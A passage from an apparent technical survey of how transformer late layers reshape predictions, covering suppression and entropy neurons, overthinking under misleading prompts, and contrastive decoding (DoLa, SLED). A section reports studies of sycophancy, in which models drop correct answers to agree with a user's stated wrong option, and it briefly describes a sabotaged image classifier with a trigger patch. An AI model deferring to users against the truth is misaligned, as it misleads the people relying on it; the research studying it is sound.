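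The suppression neurons that Lad and colleagues counted in the final layers are another example. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons are active far more often when the next token does belong to the group they suppress. A neuron that lowers the logits of years, for instance, tends to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this kind of neuron responds when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better estimate than any one alone.

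### Telling the mechanisms apart

Lowering one token's logit and dividing all the logits by a temperature can give the same top probability but different probabilities for the other tokens. Dividing the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example by a temperature of 2 gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Lowering only the leading logit, from 4 to 2.84, also gives the leader 0.63, but the other two tokens get 0.27 and 0.10. The second token remains 2.7 times as probable as the third when only the leader's logit falls, but the temperature reduces that ratio to 1.6.

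| Change | Ratios among the lower-ranked tokens | Can the top token change? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide all logits by a temperature above 1 | Move towards 1 | No |
| Lower only the leading token's logit | Stay the same | Yes, if the logit falls by more than its lead |
| Add logits for common tokens | Shift towards common tokens | Yes |

Calibration error depends only on the top probability and whether the prediction is correct, so it can't distinguish between these changes. Any of them could contribute to the confidence correction phase that Joshi and colleagues found in the last few layers. To find out which do, researchers could compare the logit gaps among the lower-ranked tokens before and after those layers. They would need a well-trained output head at the earlier layer, since a poor one could change the gaps by itself.

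### Entropy neurons after post-training

Post-training, such as instruction tuning, often makes a model overconfident, and entropy neurons are an obvious candidate for the cause. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared entropy neurons in base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They identified these neurons in each model by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then choosing the ten whose effect was most even across the vocabulary.

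The lists were nearly the same before and after post-training, with each pair of models sharing at least eight of the ten neurons. For the shared neurons, Du and colleagues also compared a ratio that combines the size of a neuron's weights with the evenness of its effect. The average difference was below 1% of the ratio's usual value in four of the five pairs and about 2% in the fifth, Llama-2-7B. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain why confidence changes after post-training.

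Their data support a narrower conclusion, that changes in these neurons' output weights are unlikely to be the cause. Du and colleagues did not measure the neurons' activations or how removing the neurons affects the output. A neuron's effect on the normalization scale depends on its activation as well as its output weights, and post-training can change the activation by altering earlier layers. If an entropy neuron's activation on some question fell from 8 in the base model to 3 in the tuned one, the tuned model would be more confident even though the neuron's weights were identical. One could test this by running both models on the same questions, recording the activations, and then setting the tuned model's entropy neurons to their base-model values. If the neurons are responsible, this should bring the tuned model's confidence closer to the base model's while leaving most of its answers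 unchanged.

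## When early layers are right and later layers override them

The last layers often change an answer's probability without changing the answer itself. In other cases they replace the answer, sometimes a correct one. A model is said to overthink when an intermediate prediction is more accurate than the final one. In language models, overthinking is clearest when the prompt contains something false, such as examples with wrong labels. Some researchers conclude that the model knows the right answer and gives a wrong one anyway. Most of the experiments also fit a simpler explanation, in which the early layers' predictions don't yet reflect the false material.

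### Overthinking in image classifiers

The current meaning of "overthinking" comes from Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*. They attached six small classifiers to image-recognition networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the way through the computation, and trained them with the original weights frozen. They say a network overthinks an image whenever one of these internal classifiers gets it right. The remaining layers only waste computation if the final prediction is also right, but do harm if it is wrong. Work on language models mostly uses the word for this second, destructive case.

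One of the networks, VGG-16, correctly classified 59% of the images in a test with 200 categories. For another 16%, or about two fifths of the network's errors, at least one internal classifier was right and the final one was wrong. In one such image, the first classifier identified a banana by its overall shape, but the final one classified it as ice cream, apparently because of details at the peeled end.

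This count overstates how well the early layers do, because they get six chances to be right and nobody knows in advance which one to trust. On a task with two categories, six random guesses would include a right answer 98% of the time. A fairer comparison is between the accuracy of one fixed early layer and that of the last layer.

Kaya and colleagues also examined a sabotaged network that classified almost any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. The fourth internal classifier still labeled 87% of these images correctly, but accuracy fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final layer. A misleading cue in the input can therefore take effect late in a network.

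### Prompts with false examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They used 14 datasets for classifying text by features such as sentiment or topic, and put up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt before each question. They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with permuted labels, where every positive review was labelled "Negative" and every negative one "Positive". With three or more classes, each class took the label of the next. They ran 1,000 prompts for each setting on 11 models of 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned, and used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer.

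They scored the readings by "calibrated accuracy", which has nothing to do with calibration in the sense of the previous sections. It corrects for a model's general preference for one label. With $k$ classes, a prediction counts as correct if the right label $y_i$ gets more probability than a threshold specific to that label:

$$\mathrm{CalAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\,p(y_i \mid x_i) > Q_{(k-1)/k}(y_i)\Bigr]$$

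Here $Q_{(k-1)/k}(y)$ is the $(k-1)/k$ quantile of label $y$'s probability over the whole dataset, which for two classes is the median. Suppose a layer gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 on positive reviews and 0.7 on negative ones. It would classify every review as positive and have 50% accuracy. But the median lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so the layer's calibrated accuracy is 100%.

The correction makes sense for measuring whether a layer separates the classes, but the corrected score can be far higher than the accuracy from stopping the model at that layer and taking its top label. Without the correction, GPT-J's early layers gave noisier results and did no better than guessing on some datasets, though Halawi and colleagues still found overthinking on most datasets.

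### Where the accuracies diverge

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and permuted examples. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the layer where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J it came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

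To measure the harm done by the late layers, they removed everything after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. They also tried removing only the late attention sublayers or only the late MLPs. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in percent. Most figures have a standard error of about 1.5.

| Model | Labels in prompt | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
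|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | Permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

With its last 12 layers removed, GPT-J gains ten points when the examples are false and loses only 1.5 when they are true. Nearly all of the gain comes from removing attention. GPT2-XL shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In GPT-NeoX the gain is 0.9 points, well within the error, and removing attention alone makes things slightly worse. GPT-NeoX may do better with a different cutoff, since stopping it at layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets and two toy variants).

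An early layer has to beat chance, as well as the full model, to show that it carries information about the right label. On a two-class task, a layer with no information would score 50% and still beat a model that had perfectly learned the swapped labels, which would score 0%. Based on the number of classes in each dataset, guessing should average roughly 36% here. GPT-J's layer 16 scores 47.7%, which is clearly above that, so it carries information about the right label.

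The evidence is weaker for some other models. In four of the 11, stopping early beat the full model on 11 of the 16 tasks. If each task were a coin toss, stopping early would win at least 11 about one time in ten, and more often if someone chose the stopping layer after seeing the curves. Llama-2-7B, however, did better at layer 19 than at its final layer on every task. The results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Of 15 ways to phrase the sentiment task SST-2, ten produced the rise and fall in GPT-J, four did not, and one gave poor accuracy regardless of the examples.

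The logit lens recovers almost nothing from the middle layers of BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on those models with the tuned lens. On SICK, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with false examples peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer of BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, then fell to chance (0.33) at the output. Overthinking therefore also appears with the tuned lens, although the early peak is only modestly above chance.

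### False induction heads

Attention accounted for most of the effect in GPT-J, so Halawi and colleagues looked for individual heads that copy the false labels. These false induction heads would match earlier inputs by category, whereas ordinary induction heads match repeated text. Given "beet", such a head would attend to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and promote "sport" if those labels were all "sport".

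Such a head must attend to labels, prefer labels that follow examples of the same class as the question, and raise the logits of the labels it attends to. A prefix-matching score captures the two requirements on attention. If the question belongs to class $c$ and head $h$ gives attention $A^h_i$ to the label of example $i$, whose class is $c_i$, then

$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} A^h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} A^h_i$$

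With three classes, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on labels from the right class and a total of 0.2 on labels from the other two scores 0.5. A head that spreads 0.9 evenly across all three classes' labels scores 0. The scores were low in the early layers of all three models examined and rose around the critical layers.

Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero. Averaged over the 14 datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted examples and lowered accuracy with correct examples by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. They had picked the heads on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, but the effect carried over to film reviews and news. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct one's, compared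 with about zero for random heads, which confirms the third requirement.

The effect varied by dataset: removing the five heads closed about a third of the gap on several datasets, but 95% on RTE, an inference task. These percentages also become erratic when the gap is small. With half of the labels permuted, for example, removing random heads widened the gap on RTE by 218%. On average, the five heads account for less than 40% of the gap. Other heads probably contribute, since removing up to 75 on the toy task helped further. Setting a head's output to zero can also disturb the model in ways that replacing it with an average would not.

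### Does the model know the right answer?

Halawi and colleagues started by conjecturing that a model in this situation represents the right answer internally but copies the wrong one. The argument depends on several premises, some with stronger evidence than others.

It has to be true that the model can do the task at all. GPT-J averages 65.5% with correct examples, so it often can.

For later layers to override a right answer, the model must also contain that answer while the prompt is misleading it. At layer 16, GPT-J scores 47.7% with permuted examples, which is above chance, but 64.0% with correct examples. The permuted examples have already lowered the score by 16 points at this layer, compared with 28 points at the output. The earlier layers where the two scores still coincide are a better place to look for an answer that the permuted examples haven't affected.

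The early reading also has to reflect something the model uses. Halawi and colleagues argue that the logit lens is more informative here than a classifier trained on hidden states, because it reads the same directions that the model decodes at the end. This is a fair point, but it doesn't establish that later layers use the early reading as an answer.

Finally, the false examples have to cause later components to displace the right label. The head removals in GPT-J support this for part of the effect.

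If these results hold, a correct label can be decoded partway through the layers, and later attention heads displace it. Saying that the model "knows" the right answer suggests something stronger, that it considered the prompt, reached the answer and then dropped it. The early layers may not have used the labels in the examples yet. Their prediction would then be the model's default, based on the association between glowing reviews and the word "Positive". When information about the labels arrives at the critical layer, the prediction changes. This would resemble a forecaster revising a base rate on new evidence, which isn't suppressing a belief even if the evidence is bad.

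Several results support this reading. The two curves coincide before the critical layer, as they would if the model hadn't yet used the examples' labels. Halawi and colleagues suggest that hidden states encode whether an example's label is correct only after that layer. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", so that only the examples could show which label to use, stopping GPT-J early no longer did better than chance. The early layers were evidently relying on what the label words mean. They do seem to pick up the answer format from the examples, since the labels as a group gain probability over the layers, but not which label goes with which text.

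Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, claims to rule out the simpler reading. All eight examples carried the same label, such as "cat", and the question described a dog. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it fell in the same way when "cat" and "dog" were swapped. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens favoured the correct answer, "dog", on nearly 100% of questions at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14. Liu argues that no process of weighing evidence would compute the correct answer and then discard it. The curves for misleading and balanced examples had already diverged at layer 3, so the early layers had responded to the labels in some way.

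Liu applied the lens only to questions about dogs. If the lens favours "dog" in the middle layers for any reason, it will be right on all of them, whatever the model has computed. The comparison condition suggests such a bias, because accuracy with balanced examples, which shouldn't mislead the model, was also near 100% at layers 9 to 11 and then fell to 49%. Scoring questions about cats with the same lens would settle whether the bias exists. A process that weighs evidence in stages can also produce a right answer partway through and still end with a wrong one.

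Liu's intervention results are firmer. In Pythia-1B, copying attention outputs from a run with balanced examples into the misled run, at layers 7, 10 and 11 of 16, raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, almost the level in the balanced run. So the effect depends on attention here too, but mainly in the middle layers rather than the final ones. Zeroing the heads that most promoted "cat" did not remove the effect, unlike zeroing the five heads in GPT-J, which suggests that other heads can produce it too.

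Some apparent overrides occur without any examples in the prompt, so they can't be explained by when the model reads the examples. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports one in which models count the characters in a word, with nothing false in the prompt. Classifiers trained on the hidden states can recover the count, but the logit lens shows later layers moving probability from the right number to wrong ones. The last MLP alone removes about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability. Some of that drop could be the general lowering of confidence that other studies found in the last MLP of GPT-2. The increased probability of wrong numbers is better evidence of an override.

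### Is following the examples a mistake?

A person who saw 40 reviews with every label swapped would probably conclude that "Negative" means positive here and answer accordingly. On this view, a model that does the same has correctly learned the task from the examples, and scoring it against the original labels counts this as a failure.

Other research counts adopting flipped labels as a success. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) uses flipped labels to test learning from context, scores the new label as correct, and finds that all the models it tested can learn the flipped tasks. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier findings that models of GPT-3's size eventually adopt inverted labels but smaller ones can't, and treats this failure as a limitation. False induction heads may also be useful. *Function Induction and Task Generalization*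 (2025) warns that removing them, or related heads that infer a rule from examples, could harm abilities such as decoding ciphers and adding in base 8.

Halawi and colleagues reply with the "A" and "B" experiment. They argue that if the model were only learning new names for the classes, meaningful and meaningless labels should produce the same readings, but the readings differ. This difference shows that the meaning of the labels influences the early layers, but not that the final answer is wrong for the task in the prompt.

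The other results are better evidence against the objection. GPT-J's average accuracy of 37.4% is close to chance, and a model that had learned the swap well would score far below chance, so on the whole GPT-J is following neither rule well. Accuracy also drops by 15 points when the example labels are random, which leaves no alternative rule to learn, and by 12 points when half of the labels are correct. Stopping at an earlier layer helps in both cases. The objection is therefore strongest for larger models, which do adopt the swap, and for prompts whose labels are consistently inverted.

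A cleaner test would give the model a reason to reject the rule. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,500 prompts in which worked examples follow a pseudoscientific rule. Each prompt includes a hint that the rule is, for instance, somebody's personal theory, and a question that calls for the real answer. Among answers that matched either reality or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real one 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. As model size increased from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, accuracy on ordinary learning from examples rose from 45% to 72%, but the share of real answers fell from 28% to 24%. The prompts never state that the rule is false, so some answers that follow it are defensible readings of an ambiguous request.

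Li and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and found MLP neurons, mostly in the last three layers, that become more active when the false examples are present and push towards the false answer. Resetting 50 of these neurons to their activity without the examples changed the margin between the answers by only 0.07. Li and colleagues searched only the last third of the network, so we can't tell from this result whether the false rule takes hold late.

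### Stored facts against the prompt

When the prompt contains a single false statement, the true and false answers can gain strength together. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". It used 10,000 facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 Small ranked the false answer above the true one 96% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B did so about 70% of the time.

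In GPT-2 Small, the logits of the true answer, "Apple", and the false answer, "Google", both rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. They stayed close until about the fifth of the 12 layers, and then "Google" pulled ahead. On average the true answer never had a clear lead, so this is competition rather than overthinking. As in GPT-J, attention contributed more to the false answer's lead than the MLPs did.

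The late layers also produce most of the attention output that favours the fact, with two heads in the last two layers accounting for about 70% of it. These heads attend to "Google" in the prompt and lower its logit rather than promoting "Apple", a mechanism that McDougall and colleagues had described as copy suppression. With both heads removed, the factual answer won 0.65% of the time, down from 4%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied those heads' attention to the false word by five, the factual answer won about half the time. Three heads in Pythia-6.9B had a similar effect. Cutting off the late layers of GPT-2 would therefore remove both the heads that copy the false word and the heads that suppress it.

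The word "Redefine" comes close to telling the model to accept the false statement, so the model's answer is hard to call a mistake. Repeating the same sentence may also encourage copying. For that reason, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the study with differently structured prompts and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B.

### When the user states a wrong opinion

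Models also give up right answers because a user disagrees, a tendency called sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a sentence naming a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before each MMLU question. Seven models of about 7 billion parameters chose the user's option 64% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made almost no difference, but attributing the opinion to a third person reduced agreement. The average includes older models such as Pythia 6.9B, which scores little better than chance on MMLU, so for those models there may have been no knowledge to override.

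They followed two options through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correct one and the user's. With logits $l_A$ to $l_D$ from the logit lens, the decision score of option $x$ is

$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - \min_j l_j}{\max_j l_j - \min_j l_j}$$

Up to layer 10 of 32, neither option stood out, with or without the opinion. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct option moved ahead on plain questions, and the user's option moved ahead when the prompt contained an opinion. With the opinion present, the correct option never built a strong lead. The curves therefore show the opinion stopping the correct answer from emerging, which isn't overthinking by the definition used here, though Wang and colleagues call it an override of learned knowledge.

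The score can't show how firm a preference is, because logits of 0, 5, 10 and 15 give the same four scores as 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. The causal test doesn't show at which layer the change happens. Swapping hidden states between plain and opinionated prompts changed how often Llama agreed with the user, but the swap was at layer 32, the last layer, where the state is nearly the output itself. Repeating the swap at every layer from 10 to 25 would show where the user's opinion starts to affect the answer.

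Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, claims on the basis of twelve open models that the attention heads most involved in judging whether an isolated statement is false overlap heavily with those most involved when a user presses a false belief. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81% but left accuracy on isolated statements at about 70%. So these heads normally help the model resist false beliefs, and the knowledge itself must be elsewhere. In this work, "know" means only that a direction in the hidden state separates true statements from false ones.

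Pandey also looked for the rise and fall that Halawi and colleagues had reported. He used the logit lens to measure the log-odds between two opposite answers at each layer, then compared runs where the model resisted the user with runs where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference in log-odds between the groups peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 at the output. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 6.6 to 3.5 over the last two layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the output. Pandey concludes that the smaller models detect the error and then override that detection, and that in the largest model the override is spread over many layers.

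The measurements don't support that conclusion well. If the model had first favoured the right answer and then switched in the runs where it gave in, the two groups would look alike in the middle layers and differ most at the end. Llama-3.1-70B shows this pattern, but it is the model said to lack a distinct override. A peak in the middle means the groups were already far apart there. The later fall could come from final layers that shrink all the logits, as entropy neurons do. Plotting only the runs where the model gave in would show whether the right answer was ever ahead.

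## Decoding that contrasts later layers with earlier ones

Some decoding methods treat what the late layers add as the more truthful part of a prediction. The best known is DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, which favours tokens that gain probability between an early layer and the output. It needs no training and no outside source of facts. DoLa should make answers more accurate when the late layers supply facts, but it should make errors worse when those layers override a correct answer, as they seem to do after false examples in the prompt.

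### How DoLa chooses a token

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a question about the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is probable at every depth because it is a plausible city name, while the right answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the higher layers. DoLa scores each token by how much probability it gains from earlier to later layers.

At every step, the model runs all $N$ layers and produces its usual distribution $q_N$. DoLa also applies the output head to the hidden state after each layer in a candidate set $\mathcal{J}$, which gives an early distribution $q_j$ per candidate. It then picks the candidate whose distribution differs most from the output:

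$$M = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \mathrm{JSD}(q_N, q_j), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \quad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that share no tokens. Chuang and colleagues reason that a large divergence means the model changed its prediction a lot after layer $M$, so the later layers probably added knowledge.

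Each token's score is the difference between its two log-probabilities, and a softmax turns the scores into a new distribution:

$$F(v) = \log q_N(v) - \log q_M(v), \qquad \hat{p}(v) = \mathrm{softmax}(F)_v$$

Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 0.50, "Olympia" 0.40 and a third token 0.10, while the early layer gives them 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The ratios of final to early probability are 0.83, 4.00 and 0.33. Dividing each ratio by their sum gives "Olympia" about 0.77, "Seattle" 0.16 and the third token 0.06, so the answer changes from "Seattle" to "Olympia".

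For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the new log-odds are the final log-odds minus the early ones:

$$\log \frac{\hat{p}(a)}{\hat{p}(b)} = \log \frac{q_N(a)}{q_N(b)} - \log \frac{q_M(a)}{q_M(b)}$$

A lead that a token already had at layer $M$ therefore doesn't count toward its score. This causes two problems, both of which had already appeared in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large one's. First, a nearly impossible token can get the highest score. If a token's probability rose from 0.0000001 to 0.00001, its ratio of 100 would give it about 95% of the probability in the Seattle example. Second, an obvious token can score too low. After "unic", the large and small models both gave "orn" a probability near 0.99, so its contrast was almost zero.

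DoLa adopts that paper's remedy, the adaptive plausibility constraint. It keeps only tokens with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's final probability:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{head}} = \{\, v : q_N(v) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w) \,\}$$

With the usual $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff in the example is 0.05, so all three tokens pass. If the final layer gives one token a probability above about 0.91, no other token can pass, so DoLa can change the final layer's top choice only when that choice has a lower probability.

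Chuang and colleagues also found that DoLa tends to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. They added a repetition penalty of 1.2, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely (a value of 1 means no penalty).

### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models. In FACTOR, the model must pick the one factually correct continuation out of four, and StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several facts. They report two main scores for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which *LoFiT* (2024) defines. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single correct answer gets the highest probability. MC2 is the share of probability that goes to true answers when a question has several. The table gives percentages without and with DoLa.

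| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | TruthfulQA, free answers both true and informative | FACTOR (Wikipedia) | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
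| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The gains are large on two of the TruthfulQA measures and mostly between zero and four points elsewhere. Part of the gain on open-ended answers comes from answering more often. The 33B model replied "I have no comment" to 38% of questions without DoLa and to 8% with it. Its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, because a refusal counts as truthful. But among informative answers, the truthful share rose from about 46% to 53%, so fewer refusals don't explain the whole gain.

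The best candidate layers differed by task. Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four ranges and used validation data to choose one. The deepest range was always best for TruthfulQA, and the shallowest was always best for the other tasks. In the 80-layer model, these were layers 60 to 79 and layers 0 to 19, where layer 0 is the embedding. They suggest that TruthfulQA's short answers consist mostly of key facts, while long continuations contain many ordinary words that are better contrasted with a shallow layer. This preference doesn't hold for every model. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on ten models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shallow half did better on validation data for TruthfulQA and the deep half did better for FACTOR.

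DoLa made decoding 1 to 8% slower in the original tests, but Sakai and colleagues measured a 24% slowdown on LLaMA-7B. The slowdown grows with the number of candidate layers, since each one requires its own pass through the output head.

### Which layer the divergence rule selects

A layer can differ from the output because it lacks the relevant facts or because the output head can't decode it. In the Seattle example, the early layer whose subtraction puts "Olympia" first has a divergence of only 0.11 bits from the output. A layer that decodes to a uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens would have a divergence of almost 1 bit, so DoLa would select it instead. Subtracting a uniform distribution doesn't change the ranking, so "Seattle" would stay first.

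Something close to this happens in newer models. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the early distributions that DoLa used on 1,000 trivia questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their entropy averaged 11.75 nats, just below the maximum of 11.76 for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was among the output's top 25. One possible cause is that the code, like DoLa's formula, skips the final normalization. Without it, the early states' small norms would produce tiny logits.

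The rule also tends to pick the shallowest layer available. For LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, Sakai and colleagues found that it chose layer 16, the first one allowed, more than 80% of the time. Chuang and colleagues report a more varied pattern when every even-numbered layer is a candidate. On news text, the most divergent layer was the embedding for 76% of ordinary tokens but only 36% of tokens in names, for which it was usually one of layers 22 to 30. They take this as evidence that the model adds facts about names late. The result shows that predictions of names change late, but a large change near the output could also be a switch from one wrong name to another.

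Their own control experiments suggest that the choice of layer matters less on TruthfulQA than their argument implies. When they always contrasted the output with the embedding layer, LLaMA-7B scored 61.7 on MC2, compared with 63.8 for the full method and 40.6 without contrast. The embedding depends only on the current token, so it contains no partly formed answer to the question. Always using layer 30, which was chosen by validation, scored 68.3, higher than the full method's dynamic choice of layer.

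On FACTOR, however, using a random layer lowered the 13B model's score on Wikipedia text from 62.6 to 54.8, while the divergence rule raised it to 66.2. These results would be consistent if the rule helps partly by avoiding harmful layers, since a nearly blank layer does no harm.

### When the late layers are wrong

DoLa's premise is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. Gupta and colleagues' results partly support this, since factual answers became the top-ranked token in the second half of Llama3-8B. But that isn't enough for DoLa, because its score rewards any token that rises late, true or not. Huang and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers that ended with a confidence of at least 0.95. Under the logit lens, both types settled at 85% of the model's depth or later and followed nearly the same path through the earlier layers, so a late rise did not indicate truth in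 these cases.

Now suppose a misleading prompt makes the late layers replace a right answer with a wrong one. The true token falls from 0.6 at the early layer to 0.4 at the output, the false one rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the remaining 0.1 is spread over tokens too unlikely to pass the threshold. The ratios of output probability to early probability are 0.67 for the true token and 1.67 for the false one. Because the early layer gave the true token a higher probability than the output does, DoLa lowers that token from 0.40 to 0.29 and raises the false one from 0.50 to 0.71.

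The prompts with permuted labels that Halawi and colleagues used should produce such cases, so running DoLa on them would be the most direct test. Related evidence from a different kind of misleading prompt points the other way. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 chat models prompts that changed a fact, such as by naming Stan Lee as the creator of a wrestling programme, and asked questions whose answers depended on the change. The correct response was to follow the prompt, and DoLa made the models do so less often. With three worked examples, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 52.3% in the 7B model and from 78.3% to 58.3% in the 13B model.

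Bi and colleagues conclude that methods like DoLa make a model overconfident in its stored knowledge. This is plausible, since Ortu and colleagues found late attention heads in GPT-2 Small that suppress a false word from the prompt, and DoLa would amplify their effect. But Bi and colleagues' questions also require several steps of reasoning, so DoLa may have made the models worse at combining facts. Asking similar questions with unchanged facts in the prompt would distinguish these explanations. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about using such methods in systems that retrieve documents to make up for a model's outdated knowledge.

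### SLED uses every layer

*SLED* (Self Logits Evolution Decoding; Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the premise but replaces the subtraction. It uses all the early layers to estimate the true distribution, then moves the final logits a limited distance towards that estimate.

The estimate relies on an analogy with training. Let $\ell_n$ be the logits after layer $n$ and $P_n$ the corresponding distribution. If the correct next token were $i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to these logits would be

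$$\nabla_{\ell_n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e_i \,\|\, P_n) = \frac{P_n - e_i}{\tau}$$

where $e_i$ puts all the probability on token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. Improving the prediction means moving against this gradient. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later layers make roughly such a move, so that $\ell_n - \ell_N$ points along the gradient for the correct token. They then ask which token fits best.

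First, SLED takes the $k$ tokens with the highest final logits and computes, for each token $i$ and each early layer $n$,

$$m_i^{(n)} = \Bigl[\max\bigl(\cos(\ell_n - \ell_N,\; P_n - e_i),\, 0\bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

It adds these values up over the layers and rescales them to sum to one, which gives a single estimate $m_i$. Layers whose change fits some token well therefore count for more. The last step updates the final logits of the $k$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the original final probability:

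$$\tilde{\ell}_i = \ell_i - \frac{\alpha}{\tau}(p_i - m_i)$$

All other tokens get a very low logit, such as −1000. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update and is unrelated to DoLa's threshold.

In the Seattle example, with log-probabilities as logits and one early layer, the cosines are 0.13 for "Seattle", 0.85 for "Olympia" and negative for the third token. Squaring and rescaling gives an estimate of 0.02, 0.98 and 0. With $\alpha = \tau = 1$, the final probabilities are 0.64 for "Olympia" and 0.28 for "Seattle". The probability of "Olympia" is lower than DoLa's 0.77 because the update can't move any logit by more than $\alpha/\tau$.

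To support the premise, Zhang and colleagues decoded every layer of three Llama-2 models on 200 true statements and found that the final layer had the lowest loss. This holds on average, as expected from training, but SLED corrects one token at a time. When late layers replace a right answer with a wrong one, SLED, like DoLa, will treat the change as an improvement.

In reported results, SLED outperformed DoLa on nearly every test. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the FACTOR score from 59.5 to 67.2 and MC1 from 38.9 to 42.2. Gains on reasoning were small. On GSM8K, the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 each improved by 0.07 points, or one problem out of 1,319.

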